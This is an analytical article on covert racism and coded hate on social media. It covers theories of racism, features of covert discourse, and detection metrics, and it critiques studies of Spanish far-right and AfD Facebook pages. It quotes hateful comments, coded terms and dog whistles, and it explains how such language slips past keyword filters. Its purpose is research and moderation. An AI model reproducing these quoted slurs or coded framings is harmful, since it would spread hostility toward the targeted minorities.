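# Covert racism and coded hate on social media, and why automated detection misses them

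## Overt and covert racism in online posts

Overt racism on social media is open hostility to a racial, ethnic or religious group, expressed through slurs, explicit claims of inferiority, threats or calls for violence. Covert racism is sanitised, indirect or deniable discrimination that avoids openly racist words. The difference matters because platforms rely partly on software to find hateful posts, and a program that searches for hateful words is likely to miss covert ones.

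Two tweets about the intelligence of Indigenous people in Ecuador show the difference between overt and covert racism. Dávila Gordillo, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2024) collected them for *Machines Do See Color* while training a program to recognise both forms. The overt tweet calls an Indigenous man stupid and uses a derogatory name for Indigenous people. The covert one tells CONAIE, a confederation of Indigenous organisations, to stop destroying things and concentrate on educating its people out of their ignorance. Its writer could defend it as advice, or even concern, but it makes sense only to a reader who already accepts that Indigenous people are ignorant.

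### Where the distinction comes from

Most of the theory comes from the United States after the civil rights movement of the 1950s and 1960s, which ended the Jim Crow system of legal segregation in the South. White Americans' answers to survey questions changed enormously over the following decades. In 1963 only 38 percent of them opposed laws against intermarriage, and by 2002 90 percent did, according to HumanProgress' *Declining racist attitudes*. Krysan and Moberg (2016) found similarly dramatic growth in white support for the principle of equality in jobs, schools and public accommodations, but stagnation or decline on other dimensions of racial attitudes.

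Openly racist speech also became less common in public conversation, though it continued in private. *The Linguistics of Color Blind Racism* (Bonilla-Silva, 2002) analysed interviews from the late 1990s with 41 white college students and 83 residents of the Detroit area. One student and six Detroit residents used dated terms such as "colored", and nobody used the harshest anti-Black slur as a legitimate word. Yet most of the students admitted to hearing or telling racist jokes among friends, and six of them repeated the jokes to the interviewer. However, *Racism* (Olivier, Clair and Denis, 2019) describes political developments in the 2010s that suggested a resurgence of overt racism in western democracies.

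Scholars disagree about what replaced openly racist speech, and political psychologists looked for the answer in individual attitudes. Their theory of symbolic racism, from the early 1980s, describes a belief that Black Americans violate cherished values such as hard work, combined with a dislike of them as a group. According to the encyclopedia entry *Symbolic and Modern Racism*, the belief is called "symbolic" because it grows out of abstract moral values and has little to do with a person's own interests or experiences. In the 1990s Donald Kinder and Lynn Sanders developed a closely related concept, racial resentment, and measured it by asking people whether they agreed with a short series of statements. *Racial Resentment and White Opposition to Race-Conscious Programs* (Feldman and Huddy, 2005) reproduces the series. One statement is that Black people could be just as well off as whites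 if they would only try harder. Another is that Irish, Italian and Jewish Americans overcame prejudice and worked their way up, and that Black Americans should do the same "without any special favors".

Bonilla-Silva starts from society and its hierarchy. He describes the new form of racism, which he calls colour-blind, as an ideology that people use to defend existing racial inequality while professing not to see race. It has four themes: an abstract appeal to equal opportunity, cultural explanations of why minorities do worse, the idea that segregation is natural, and the claim that discrimination has nearly ended. The sociologist Rodney Coates developed the term covert racism in similarly structural terms. His 2008 definition covers practices, policies and norms that people use "to mask the structural racial apparatus", and he says their social purpose is to keep distance between racial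 majorities and minorities.

The choice between these accounts affects how a researcher reads a post. Racial resentment is a state of mind, and a single post is weak evidence of it. Under the structural accounts, the writer's feelings matter less than the image of the group that the post perpetuates, so a reader can label the post without guessing at a motive. This makes the structural accounts easier to apply to text, but a post can then count as racist even if its writer bears no ill will.

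### Five features of covert discourse

Dávila Gordillo and colleagues draw on earlier research to identify five features that recur in covertly racist talk, although the particular stereotypes vary by country. The first is a stereotype expressed in inoffensive words. Their example is the stereotype of Asian Americans as "nerds". The word is mild, and people use it for all sorts of others, but here it assigns one character to a whole population.

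The second feature is racial codes, which are words, numbers, emoji or phrases that stand for a group or a hateful idea among people who know the code. A code that also has an innocent meaning for the general audience is a dog whistle. *Hate Speech and Covert Discrimination on Social Media* (Ben-David and Matamoros-Fernández, 2016) cites earlier research on extremists who wrote "Zionists" where they meant Jews. Many people use that word in its ordinary political sense, so the word alone does not prove that a post is antisemitic. *Racial Code Words* (Pfeiffer and Hu, 2023) reviews research across disciplines because comprehensive knowledge of how people use these codes was lacking.

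People also express racism covertly through disclaimers and politeness, as Bonilla-Silva's interviews document. Four students and ten Detroit residents used some version of "I'm not prejudiced, but", and eight students and twelve residents mentioned that some of their best friends belonged to a minority. About a quarter of the students said that they were not Black and so did not know, usually just before taking a firm position. About half the students softened their views with diminutives, saying they were "a little bit" against affirmative action or "just a bit concerned" about the children of mixed marriages.

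None of these phrases is racist in itself, and Bonilla-Silva concedes that an analyst can mistake an honest "I don't know" for a manoeuvre. He interprets them in light of the rest of the interview. One woman cited her mixed-race nephew as proof that she could not be prejudiced, then called Black people naturally more aggressive than whites. A moderator who sees the remark about the nephew in a two-line comment cannot check it against the rest of a conversation.

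Joking talk, the fourth feature, falls somewhere between private and public speech and gives the speaker an excuse. An American who drops "adios" or "hasta la vista" into an English sentence may be saying a playful goodbye or telling Spanish speakers to leave. One of the Ecuadorian tweets proposes to "play carnaval" with Indigenous people because they supposedly fear water. To understand the joke, readers must know that Ecuadorians celebrate carnival by soaking one another and recognise the old insult about Indigenous people's cleanliness.

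*Race and Ethnicity in Facebook Images and Text* (Criss, 2025) cites research showing that humorous framing helps memes hide hateful intent from moderators and spread widely. It also suggests that covert racism might suit Facebook in particular because people there mostly post under their own names, and subtle racism carries less risk of social isolation than open racism.

The last form of covert racism is denying other people's experience. Speakers tell members of a minority that they are too sensitive, or say that they don't see race. Researchers call such remarks microinvalidations, a type of microaggression, which is a small everyday slight against a minority. One student quoted by Bonilla-Silva complained that the university was so touchy that a small slip could bring a protest the next day, and when asked for an example, mentioned a professor using a racial slur.

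This feature has the weakest scientific support of the five. Lilienfeld (2017) argued that research on microaggressions had not adequately scrutinized its core assumptions and was far from ready for practical use, though a revised version might hold promise. People who dispute that a particular incident was racist are also sometimes right, and a rule that treated every such dispute as covert racism would not account for those cases.

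### Implicit hate speech, and hate speech in law

Computer scientists came to the same territory with different terms. They divide hate speech into explicit and implicit, and implicit hate speech is hateful text whose meaning a reader must infer. ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Hatred*, built one of the main datasets from the tweets of prominent American hate groups and sorted the implicit examples into six types:

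- white grievance, which casts the majority as the real victims of racism
- incitement to violence, including praise for hate groups and their ideologies
- language that implies a group's inferiority
- irony
- stereotypes and misinformation
- threats and intimidation

Grievance, incitement and stereotypes made up almost nine-tenths of ElSherief and colleagues' first batch of 4,153 implicitly hateful tweets. Only 3.2 percent of the hateful tweets in the full dataset contained an expletive, compared with 69.8 percent in an older collection that other researchers had assembled by searching for hate terms. Part of that gap arose because the team had removed tweets containing listed slurs and swear words before labelling. Their data contain far more implicit than explicit hate, but because of this filtering, that difference is weak evidence of how common each is on Twitter.

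Explicit hate speech corresponds fairly well to overt racism, but implicit hate speech and covert racism overlap less. Sanitised stereotypes and joking talk have obvious counterparts among the six types of implicit hate speech, and denial overlaps with white grievance, but polite disclaimers have no category. Some tweets in the implicit class also fit covert racism poorly, because they name race openly, as in a demand to end all non-white immigration, or express hostility based on gender as well as ethnicity. A program's score on implicit hate speech is therefore only a rough guide to how it would handle covert racism.

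Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty, requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that constitutes incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. National laws differ widely. Germany, for example, forbids Nazi content that is legal in the United States, as Ben-David and Matamoros-Fernández point out. Researchers generally define hate speech more broadly. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) defines it as any speech that directly attacks a group or its members, or promotes hate towards them, because of their identity. No definition is universally accepted, according to Branco Di Fátima in the first book of the *Online Hate Speech Trilogy*, and platforms write their own. Much covert racism falls short of incitement, including the tweet about educating Indigenous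 people out of their ignorance, which doesn't call for harm to anyone.

### Prejudice or conservative opinion?

*Racism, Sociology of* (Clair and Denis 2015) notes that a number of social scientists regret the extension of the word "racism" from openly racist attitudes to subtle and diffuse processes. The sharpest criticism is that measures of covert racism may count ordinary conservative opinion as prejudice. A person who believes that anyone can succeed by working hard will agree that Black people can, and that answer raises their score on the racial resentment scale. The political scientists Paul Sniderman and Edward Carmines went further in a passage that appears in the National Academies' *America Becoming* (2001), concluding from survey experiments that it was simply wrong to treat prejudice as a primary source of opposition to affirmative action.

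Feldman and Huddy tested whether the resentment scale measures prejudice or a principled dislike of government help. In 2000 and 2001, their interviewers asked 760 white residents of New York State how strongly they favoured special college scholarships for students in the top 15 percent of their school class. The interviewers randomly varied the wording, describing the scholarships as for Black students or for white students, with further versions that specified poor or middle-class students. People who score high on the scale should oppose only the scholarships for Black students if it measures prejudice, but all of the scholarships if it measures a principled dislike of government help.

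Among liberals, the estimated probability of supporting scholarships for Black students fell from over 0.9 at the lowest level of resentment to almost 0.1 at the highest, while support for scholarships for white students barely changed, as would be expected if the scale measured prejudice. Among conservatives, support fell as resentment rose almost regardless of who would benefit, which fits the objection that the scale measures something closer to ideology. Conservatives did favour white students over Black students on average, but their resentment scores did not account for this bias. The comparison rests on small groups, with 169 liberals and 165 conservatives spread over four versions of the question.

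In defense of the scale, *Understanding "No Special Favors"* (Simmons and Bobo, 2019) examined how respondents explained their answers and found that the scale fundamentally measures racial concerns and only minimally captures non-racial politics. Those concerns were more about the relative position of racial groups than personal animosity. *A Puzzle of Racial Attitudes* addressed the charge that resentment is merely opposition to racial policies. Across five further samples, a statistical model that treated the two as separate fitted the data better than one that combined them.

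These replies are good evidence that people have race in mind when they answer, but they do not make the scale a valid test of any one person or refute the finding about conservatives. That finding is consistent with research by the sociologist Philip Schwadel, in which white religious conservatives tended to support right-leaning policies whatever their racial attitudes. *How racial resentment relates to political conservatism across different White religious groups* (Dolan, 2026) reports this research. A person's position on a policy is therefore poor evidence of prejudice by itself.

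The dispute extends to immigration. Kaufmann (2017), in *'Racial Self-Interest' is not Racism*, found that most British and American respondents of all races thought a white majority could want less immigration out of racial self-interest, which they distinguished from racism. Such a survey shows how the public uses the word "racism", but not why people want less immigration. A theorist of group position such as Bobo would probably count racial self-interest as part of racism.

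Covert racism is much easier to study in posts if it is defined by what a text says about a group. Dávila Gordillo and colleagues count a tweet as covertly racist when it describes the actions or character of Indigenous people in a way that reproduces the idea of them as a lesser, dominated group. By analogy, a post that asks for lower immigration would count only if it also portrayed immigrants as lesser, for example by giving as its reason that they are dirty. Some cases are still hard to classify. The survey statement about Black people trying harder would probably count as covert racism if someone posted it unprompted, since that person chose to single out the group, whereas a survey respondent only agreed with a sentence an interviewer read aloud. Annotators, who label posts so that a program can learn from them, do not always agree on such cases.

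### How detection works and how researchers score it

Most automated detection uses three kinds of program. A keyword filter flags any post that contains an item from a fixed list. A classifier learns from labelled examples to sort posts into categories such as hateful and not hateful. A large language model (LLM) is a general text model that a moderator can ask, in plain language, to judge or explain a post.

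Researchers score all three with the same measures. Precision is the share of flagged posts that the program was right to flag. Recall is the share of all hateful posts that it flagged. A program can raise either one cheaply, by flagging almost nothing or almost everything, so researchers often combine them in F1, their harmonic mean, which runs from 0 to 1 and stays low if either part is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

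Suppose 1,000 posts include 100 hateful ones, 40 overt and 60 covert. A keyword filter flags 50 posts, 40 of which are hateful. Its precision is 40 ÷ 50, or 0.8, and its recall is 40 ÷ 100, or 0.4. Its F1 score is 0.64 ÷ 1.2, or about 0.53. If 36 of the 40 correctly flagged posts were overt and 4 were covert, the filter found 90 percent of the overt racism but under 7 percent of the covert racism, a difference the F1 score doesn't show.

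## What the Facebook pages of Spanish far-right parties showed, 2009–2013

Political parties are a good place to look for covert racism. They write under their own names and need votes, so even parties hostile to a minority have reasons to avoid slurs. Ben-David and Matamoros-Fernández studied activity from 2009 to 2013 on the official Facebook pages of seven Spanish far-right organisations. They concluded that the parties mostly implied discrimination, through repeated association, images and links, while followers wrote slurs and threats in the comments. The pages contain much covert hostility to immigrants and Muslims. However, some of the parties were more openly racist than this conclusion suggests, and the study offers little evidence that their posts caused the comments.

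### The pages and the method

The Spanish far right was weak in these years. Its most successful parties, Plataforma per Catalunya (PxC) and España 2000, held seats on municipal councils. According to *Estrategias de comunicación de la nueva extrema derecha española* (2020), both had dropped the military look and Francoist symbols of the older far right and won some local support with an anti-immigration message. The other five organisations studied were Democracia Nacional (DN), FE-La Falange, Movimiento Social Republicano (MSR), Alternativa Española (AES) and Nudo Patriota Español (NPe), an association rather than a party. For comparison, the study also included the page of the Partido Popular (PP), the large right-wing party that came to power in 2011.

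The seven far-right pages supplied about 15,600 posts and the PP page 32,343. The far-right pages had small audiences. The most popular, España 2000's, had 8,605 likes by April 2014, compared with 61,446 for the PP's.

The researchers collected the posts, comments and likes with Netvizz, a program that copied data from public pages through Facebook's data interface. They then looked for frequent words and for pairs of words that appeared within two words of each other. After reading the posts, they sorted the vocabulary into nine clusters: Spain, immigration, the independence movement, insults, Islam, and one each for Moroccans, Black people, Romanians and South Americans. To compare pages of different sizes, they divided the number of times a cluster's words appeared by the number of posts and comments on the page that year.

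For every page and year, the researchers took the ten images and ten links with the most likes, shares and comments, which gave them 272 images and 306 links. Two annotators sorted these by hand into categories such as anti-immigration, Spanish nationalism and general party information. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.957 for images and 0.661 for links, so the results for links are less certain. The researchers also mapped which other Facebook pages each party had liked.

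### Immigration, crime and danger

The far-right pages differed greatly in how much they discussed immigration. The median frequency of words in the immigration cluster was 30 percent on the PxC page, 8 percent on España 2000's, 6 percent on DN's and 1 percent on the PP's. A figure of 30 percent means 30 uses of the listed words per 100 posts and comments. It is not the share of posts that used them, because a single post can use several. The difference between PxC and the PP is too large for this to matter much.

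These parties were open about their position on immigration. López Ortega notes in *La marginalidad electoral y política de la extrema derecha valenciana (2003-2015)* that España 2000 even describes itself as "anti-immigration". Frequent talk about immigration is not racist in itself, so the words used around it are more informative. On the PxC page, immigration often appeared near the Spanish words for "illegals", "Islamists" and "threaten". The pages of PxC, España 2000 and DN all regularly associated immigration with crime, which the PP did not directly do.

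Two official posts show how much this material varies. In June 2012, PxC asked the government to make arriving in Spain without papers a crime. This is a demand about the law, and by itself it would not count as covert racism under a definition based on what a text says about a group. In May 2013, España 2000 wrote that immigrants were in prison at four times the rate of Spaniards and concluded "more immigrants, more delinquency". That post uses a statistic and a slogan to present immigrants in general as a source of crime, and it contains no word that would appear on a list of slurs.

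Ben-David and Matamoros-Fernández argue that much of the discrimination lies in repetition. On the PxC page, the word *peligrosos* ("dangerous") appeared next to a word from the Islam cluster 48 times in 2012 and 67 times, more than once a week, in 2013. A moderator who saw one of these posts might reasonably leave it up. A regular reader would see the same association repeatedly, but a program that judges each post separately cannot take the earlier ones into account.

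The argument is sound, but the count is weak evidence for it. *Peligrosos* is a masculine plural, and the only Spanish plural in the Islam cluster is *islamistas*, so many of the matches were probably some version of "dangerous Islamists", which could refer to Muslims in general or to violent extremists. The numbers are also raw counts that combine the party's posts with its followers' comments. Activity increased on nearly all the pages over the period, so the rise from 48 to 67 may reflect a busier page.

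Several other clusters mix neutral and offensive words. The Moroccan cluster combines the neutral words for Moroccans and North Africans with an offensive one, and the cluster for Black people combines "African" with slurs. The Islam cluster contains "Islamists" and "Islamisation" but not the ordinary Spanish word for Muslims or the word for mosque, so it leaves out much of what people wrote about Muslims.

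The insults cluster has the same problem. It averaged 7.0 percent on España 2000's page, 6.7 percent on DN's and 4.6 percent on PxC's, and the use of insults rose over time. But it includes general swearing, "parasites" and "savages", as well as "reds" and "Marxists", which on a far-right page are usually aimed at political opponents. Offensive names for Moroccans and South Americans were among the words most often found beside these insults, so some of the abuse was clearly racist, but the percentages do not measure how much.

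### Popular images

The researchers report that 18.71 percent of the most popular far-right images were anti-immigration, a category they defined as making immigrants scapegoats for the problems of the Spanish population. The figure is the plain average of the seven pages' percentages, and PxC accounts for more than half of it. Without PxC the average is about 9 percent. The breakdown by page shows how unusual PxC was:

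| Page | Anti-immigration share of top images | Largest category of top images |
|---|---|---|
| PxC | 75% | Anti-immigration (75%) |
| España 2000 | 31% | Anti-immigration (31%) |
| DN | 11% | Spanish nationalism (30%) |
| MSR | 7% | Antiestablishment (37%) |
| FE-La Falange | 4% | Spanish nationalism (37%) |
| AES | 3% | Religious symbols and Catholic values (33%) |
| NPe | 0% | Spanish nationalism (24%) |
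| PP | 0% | General party information (80%) |

The samples behind these percentages are small. PxC joined Facebook in April 2011, so at ten images a year its 75 percent comes from 30 images at most. They are also the images that followers liked, shared and discussed most, so they show what the audience responded to better than what the party usually posted. Three-quarters is still a striking proportion. But hostility to immigrants was the most popular subject on only two of the seven pages, and other subjects were far more popular on the rest, so calling it typical of all seven would be misleading.

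PxC and España 2000 posted images that used crude humour to portray Muslims as pigs or as primitive people who favour stoning women. The parties could excuse these images as jokes, but portraying a religious group as pigs comes close to explicitly calling its members inferior and is arguably overt racism. The researchers write that PxC, España 2000 and DN posted "explicit multimodal content" that discriminated against immigrants. Their conclusion that the parties primarily implied discrimination therefore applies best to the other four organisations, which discussed immigration much less.

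However, a keyword filter that reads only the text of a post would miss these images, because it would find nothing in a cartoon with a harmless caption.

### Links and page likes

The far-right parties shared more links than anything else, followed by photos, whereas the PP mainly posted written updates. A quarter of the far right's most popular links were anti-immigration, and the PP posted no such links. The PP's own website supplied 91 percent of its most popular links. The far-right parties' own sites supplied 41 percent of theirs, and the rest led to blogs, social media and news outlets.

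A link lets a party pass on a claim without writing it. In 2013, for example, DN linked to a blog page whose address translates as "this is how the dear immigrants treat us". The phrase is sarcastic but politely worded. The hostile material is on another website, so a program that checks only the Facebook post will miss it. Ben-David and Matamoros-Fernández suggest that posting such links could be a deliberate way around Facebook's rules. They connect it with information laundering, the idea that hate groups make their views seem legitimate by placing them among news stories, links and popular culture.

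However, a party may link to its preferred websites simply to share them, and many of the links had nothing to do with immigrants. Links were also common in ordinary campaigning. *La extrema-derecha en Facebook* (Sánchez Duarte and Rodríguez Esperanza, 2013) examined everything that España 2000 and DN posted during the general election campaign of 4 to 20 November 2011. More than half of España 2000's posts contained a link, most often to the blog of one of its own candidates.

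The seven organisations seldom liked one another's pages, except for DN, FE-La Falange and NPe, which belonged to the same coalition. MSR and España 2000 liked the pages of far-right parties abroad, including the French Front National and Sweden's Nationaldemokraterna, but those parties did not like theirs back. When the researchers also mapped the pages that these pages had liked, they found the PP connected to the mainstream Spanish media and the far right connected to a network of nationalist parties, most of them opposed to immigration.

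The researchers count liking and sharing as ways covert discrimination circulates, and note that Facebook's rules covered what people posted but not how others passed it on. This stretches the idea of covert racism considerably. A user who likes a link to an anti-immigration website has helped to spread it but has made no statement about any group, and people press the button for many reasons. Likes are still useful as context, because a party's joke about Muslims is less likely to be innocent if the party also follows openly xenophobic parties.

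### Who wrote the slurs

The comments included open racism that Facebook's rules prohibited. In March 2013, a user of España 2000's page told the party to throw Molotov cocktails at mosques. According to Ben-David and Matamoros-Fernández, insults against immigrants and Catalans were especially common in the comments on all the pages, while the parties "did not post textual status updates that contained overt hate speech".

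The researchers based this division between parties and followers on a close reading of posts and comments chosen for being controversial. This is a reasonable way to find examples, but it does not establish how often parties or followers used slurs. The word statistics can't be used to check the division either, because they combine posts with comments.

Sánchez Duarte and Rodríguez Esperanza quote posts that contradict the claim. España 2000 published almost a hundred posts during the 2011 campaign, a third of them about immigration. After a newspaper described its march against a mosque as xenophobic, the party wrote that Moroccans were the only people who hated anyone, and that they wanted to invade Spain and subjugate its people. It referred to them with the same word that the later study classes as a slur. Five days later it used the word again to announce three arrests, then asked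 people to vote for España 2000.

Both posts accompanied a link to a news item. Facebook's data interface classified links separately from plain status updates, so the statement about "textual status updates" may be technically true. But a reader of the page would have seen España 2000 itself use a slur. DN chose its words more carefully but was hardly more covert. In one post it listed incidents of "Maghrebi terror" and promised that when the party arrived, "they" would leave.

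Ben-David and Matamoros-Fernández also argue that analysing only the text would have found no hate speech by the parties and missed the covert discrimination. This is partly right, since counting the words in a post can't reveal what is in a cartoon or on a linked website. But their own text analysis found the association of immigrants with crime, and anyone reading España 2000's posts would also have found the slurs. The argument is much stronger against a simple search for hateful words in the parties' status updates, which would probably have found none for most of the parties.

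### Did the posts provoke the comments?

The study's conclusion makes a stronger claim, that covert discrimination by the parties "triggered" overt hate speech by their followers. Some exchanges seem to fit this. In 2012, for example, DN posted an anti-immigration link, and a user replied, "Spaniard unemployed, immigrant extradited. I think it's fair." A post blaming immigrants for crime could plausibly encourage people who already dislike them to speak up.

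A user wrote the strongest example, the call to attack mosques, in March 2013. The researchers present it as a response to demonstrations that España 2000 organised in 2011 against a planned mosque in the town of Onda, but more than a year had passed since then. Something more recent may have prompted it, or the user may have held the same views all along.

Followers of a far-right party's page probably chose it because they agreed with it, and some would have written racist comments under almost any post. A researcher could separate the effect of the posts from the character of the audience by comparing comments under posts about immigration with comments by the same people under posts about other subjects. The study does not report such a comparison, although the data would have allowed at least a rough one, because Facebook supplied the time of each comment and the post it belonged to.

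Sánchez Duarte and Rodríguez Esperanza found that during the 2011 campaign, immigration accounted for 33 percent of both posts and comments on España 2000's page, so immigration posts drew no more comments on average than other posts. Most comments briefly expressed agreement. The figures cover only a little over two weeks and do not distinguish racist comments from the rest.

The PP page also fits the claim poorly, because hostile comments appeared there without the party hinting at them. The PP posted no anti-immigration links, and none of its most popular images were anti-immigration. Yet some of its followers complained that there were too many foreigners with too many rights, and others used an offensive diminutive for Moroccans. These comments are hard to reconcile with the researchers' later statement that, apart from abuse of Catalans, the hate speech and covert discrimination found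 on the far-right pages did not appear on the PP's. The PP page did have much less anti-immigrant abuse, which may be due to the party's posts, its audience or both.

Catalans were the main target of abuse on the PP page, where the insults came from commenters rather than the party. The word that appeared most often next to an insult was "Catalans" in 2011 and "nationalists" in 2012, when the Catalan independence process began. "Catalans" also often appeared next to an insult on DN's page, and the strong language on NPe's page was aimed mainly at Catalans and separatists.

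The researchers treat this as hate speech. Abuse of Catalans as a people fits the definition of overt racism if they are considered an ethnic group, but abuse of nationalists or separatists targets a political position. A word count cannot distinguish the two when a commenter uses "Catalans" to mean supporters of independence. The published breakdown of images omits the annotators' category for images against separatism, and the percentages for NPe add up to only 84, so the images do not resolve the question either.

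### The chain of liability transference

Ben-David and Matamoros-Fernández attribute the division between parties and followers to the way Facebook assigned responsibility, which they call a chain of liability transference. Facebook hosted the pages but required users, in its terms of service, to promise not to post hate speech, which passed responsibility for hateful content from the company to its users. The owner of a page was answerable to Facebook for its own posts but not for its followers' comments. A party could therefore post a link about a mosque, leave its followers to write the slurs, and stay within the rules.

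Facebook's definition of hate speech helped the parties. It covered content that "directly attacks people" on grounds such as race, national origin or religion, and a link to a crime story does not directly attack anyone. The company also relied largely on users to report violations. The researchers argue that the parties' posts circulated in isolated far-right networks, where few readers would take offence and report them. This is plausible, but their map shows which pages liked which others, not who read the posts. The pages were public, so anyone could visit them and report a comment.

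The word "transference" also suggests that the parties acted deliberately, but the researchers say they did not investigate whether the parties avoided overt hate speech to comply with Facebook's rules. PxC and España 2000 had already moderated their image to appeal to voters, which would have given them a different reason to avoid slurs, on any platform. Party officials may also write more cautiously than anonymous members of the public, though España 2000's campaign posts suggest that this caution had limits.

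The parties could control the comments on their pages. Rieder et al. (2015) explain in *Data critique and analytical opportunities for very large Facebook Pages* that a page's administrator could delete comments and ban users. A party that left up a call to burn mosques had therefore either failed to notice it or decided to tolerate it. Ertzeid (2021) reports in *How do political parties stop hate speech on Facebook?* that Norwegian parties later told researchers they hid or deleted hateful comments and felt responsible for them. Courts have also sometimes found that responsibility can extend beyond the commenter. In *Sanchez v. France* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights upheld a fine on a politician who had left followers' Islamophobic comments on his Facebook wall, under a post that Völkerrechtsblog dates to October 2011.

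The chain is therefore a good description of a gap in Facebook's rules, under which a party could benefit from open racism without writing any. It is not evidence that the parties planned this, or that they wrote as they did because of Facebook's rules.

### What Facebook did about it

The researchers could see only what was on the pages when they collected the data. They did not know which posts users had reported, what Facebook had removed, or whether its software had examined the rest. This matters for their conclusion that discriminatory practices on Facebook went "undetected". The call to attack mosques was evidently still there when they collected the comments, so the company had either missed it or chosen to leave it up. A moderator may have looked at the links, images and repeated associations and decided that they broke no rule.

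Deleted comments create further uncertainty. When Bernhard Rieder, who developed Netvizz, and his colleagues used a modified version of it to study a very large Egyptian page, they could retrieve an average of 484 comments per post, while Facebook's counter showed 657. They could not establish why more than a quarter were missing. Users may have withdrawn comments or closed their accounts, and administrators may have deleted some. The loss on the Spanish pages could have been larger or smaller. If the missing comments were disproportionately abusive, the study underestimates how much overt racism followers wrote, and the followers of a party that diligently deleted slurs would seem politer than they were.

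There are no figures for how well Facebook's detection technology worked from 2009 to 2013. In May 2013, after a campaign against pages that promoted violence, the company admitted that its systems for identifying and removing hate speech had not worked as well as it wanted, according to the BBC's *Facebook bows to campaign groups over 'hate speech'*. Facebook (2018) first published numbers on automated detection for October 2017 to March 2018. In the first quarter of 2018, it removed 2.5 million pieces of hate speech, and its technology had flagged 38 percent of them before a user did, compared with 86 percent for graphic violence, as Fortune (2018) reported. The 38 percent figure does not measure recall, because it leaves out hate speech that nobody found.

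A better way to study a platform's response is to report posts and record what happens. Spain's Observatory on Racism and Xenophobia now monitors platforms' responses every month. In May 2026 it identified 31,003 hateful or discriminatory items on social media, and platforms removed 65 percent of the content reported to them, according to Digital Watch's *Spain reports higher removal of online hate speech content*. Researchers who want to repeat the original study on Facebook would need another way to collect the posts and comments, because Netvizz has not worked since August 2019 (Pfurtscheller, 2020).

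## Later studies of party pages and their comment sections

Studies from other countries partly match the Spanish finding that parties imply discrimination and their followers state it. During the 2025 election campaign, commenters on posts by Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), a German far-right party, called migrants animals and demanded the demolition of mosques. The party usually chose its words more carefully, but its images were often blunt, and many of its followers also used sarcasm and insinuation. The division between party and followers is therefore less clear than the Spanish study suggests. Few researchers have measured posts and comments separately, and none has shown that the posts cause the comments.

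### The AfD's posts before the 2025 election

*The AfD on Facebook* (2025), by Democracy Reporting International, an organisation that promotes democracy worldwide, is the largest study of the party's posts. It covers 957 official AfD accounts, which published about 53,000 posts between 1 December 2024 and 17 February 2025, six days before the vote. The accounts ranged from those of the national party and its lead candidate, Alice Weidel, to those of municipal branches. The researchers used a program that looks for recurring word patterns to group posts by subject, counted the most frequent word pairs, and read posts themselves.

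About 70 percent of the posts they could download promoted the AfD and its candidates, and about 7 percent attacked opponents. Common word pairs included "Alice Weidel", "vote for the AfD" and "time for", which opens many of the party's slogans. Any campaign page repeats names and slogans, so a simple count of word pairs hides hostile material. The Spanish researchers learned more from word pairs because they looked specifically at words near their immigration terms.

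The hostility is easier to see in individual posts. One of the most popular, with 21,000 likes, came from the AfD's branch in Schleswig-Holstein. It asked readers whether they were fed up with "Talahons", a slang word for young men with a migrant background that the party often uses as an insult. It described them as "cultural enrichers" who relax in shisha bars while hardworking citizens are at work. "Enrichers" is a compliment used as an insult, and a keyword filter would probably not flag it. After the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, AfD pages called for the return of Syrian "refugees", using inverted commas to suggest that they were not really refugees, and wished them a good flight.

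Other posts were harsh but aimed at politicians. After an Afghan man carried out a deadly knife attack in Aschaffenburg in January 2025, the party called the victims "firewall deaths", referring to the mainstream parties' refusal to cooperate with the AfD, known as the "firewall". This is an ugly accusation against opponents, but it doesn't describe migrants as inferior. Democracy Reporting International did not sort the posts into racist and non-racist ones, so its percentages cannot show how much of the campaign was covertly racist.

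### AI-generated images

AfD accounts of all sizes often illustrated their posts with AI-generated images and videos, which they rarely labelled as such. The images typically show Germans as white and smiling, and migrants as dark-skinned men who glower or scheme. In a video on Weidel's page, viewers were asked whether they remembered how beautiful Germany used to be, over warmly lit scenes of children and dancing women. The video then cut to hundreds of male refugees walking down a street in cold, washed-out colours. It received more than 29,000 reactions.

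A generated image can match a stereotype exactly, while an existing photograph may not fit the message. After the knife attack in Aschaffenburg, the AfD politician Björn Höcke posted that an Afghan had killed a two-year-old and that "our children" were no longer safe. The image showed a dark-skinned man looming behind three light-haired children, although the child who died had an immigrant background.

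In January 2025 the media authority for Berlin and Brandenburg ruled on a video in which the AfD's Brandenburg branch showed dark-skinned people in threatening scenes. It ordered the party to delete the video or keep it from viewers under 16. The AfD called this "censorship" and contested the ruling. Within days, the branch posted a similar video, in which caricatured Black men harassed German women and dealt drugs in parks. Such a video contains no slur, but its message about Black men is hard to mistake, so the term "covert" doesn't quite fit.

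Democracy Reporting International gives examples of the AfD using AI-generated images to portray migrants as dangerous, but it gives no count of these images and does not compare the AfD's use of AI with that of other parties.

An experiment suggests why a party might prefer fear and jokes to open abuse. Schmid, Greipl and Rieger (2026), in *Subtle Cues, Major Shifts*, tracked the eye movements of 141 mostly young social media users in Germany as they looked at hostile posts. Posts that portrayed a group as a threat, or mocked it, held at least as much attention as explicit hostility. Participants also found these posts more acceptable, even though they thought the ones about threats were more likely to incite violence. The experiment measured only users' reactions, and a party may have other reasons for what it posts.

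### What people wrote under the AfD's posts

In *Framing hate*, Teklay, Schoorl and Chulick (2025) read comments as well as posts from the same campaign. The International Network Against Cyber Hate (INACH), an EU-funded network of organisations that campaign against online hate and run complaints offices, published the study. They selected nine Facebook posts, nine YouTube videos and about ten X posts, all related to migration, and looked for four ways of presenting migrants: as criminals or a security threat, as an economic burden, as culturally incompatible, and as part of a plot to take over the country.

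The party kept mostly to crime and security, which featured in eight of the nine videos and almost all the Facebook posts. Commenters used all four themes, and some were openly racist. One wrote "Out with the animals" on X, and a Facebook user wanted to tear down all mosques. On YouTube, however, relatively few comments repeated any of the themes. Many just promised to vote for the party, and people who wrote about culture often did so indirectly, for example by complaining that public places felt "like Somalia or Afghanistan".

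Teklay and colleagues conclude that the audience intensified and radicalised the party's message. Their quotations show that some commenters did. But they don't state how many comments they analysed or what share were hateful, and they chose no posts on other subjects for comparison. The study is therefore useful evidence of the range of comments but poor evidence of how common each kind was. It also contains slips. The text gives 1,870 as the highest number of comments on any video, while the appendix lists one with 7,876, and an identical comment about rapists appears among the examples from both Facebook and X.

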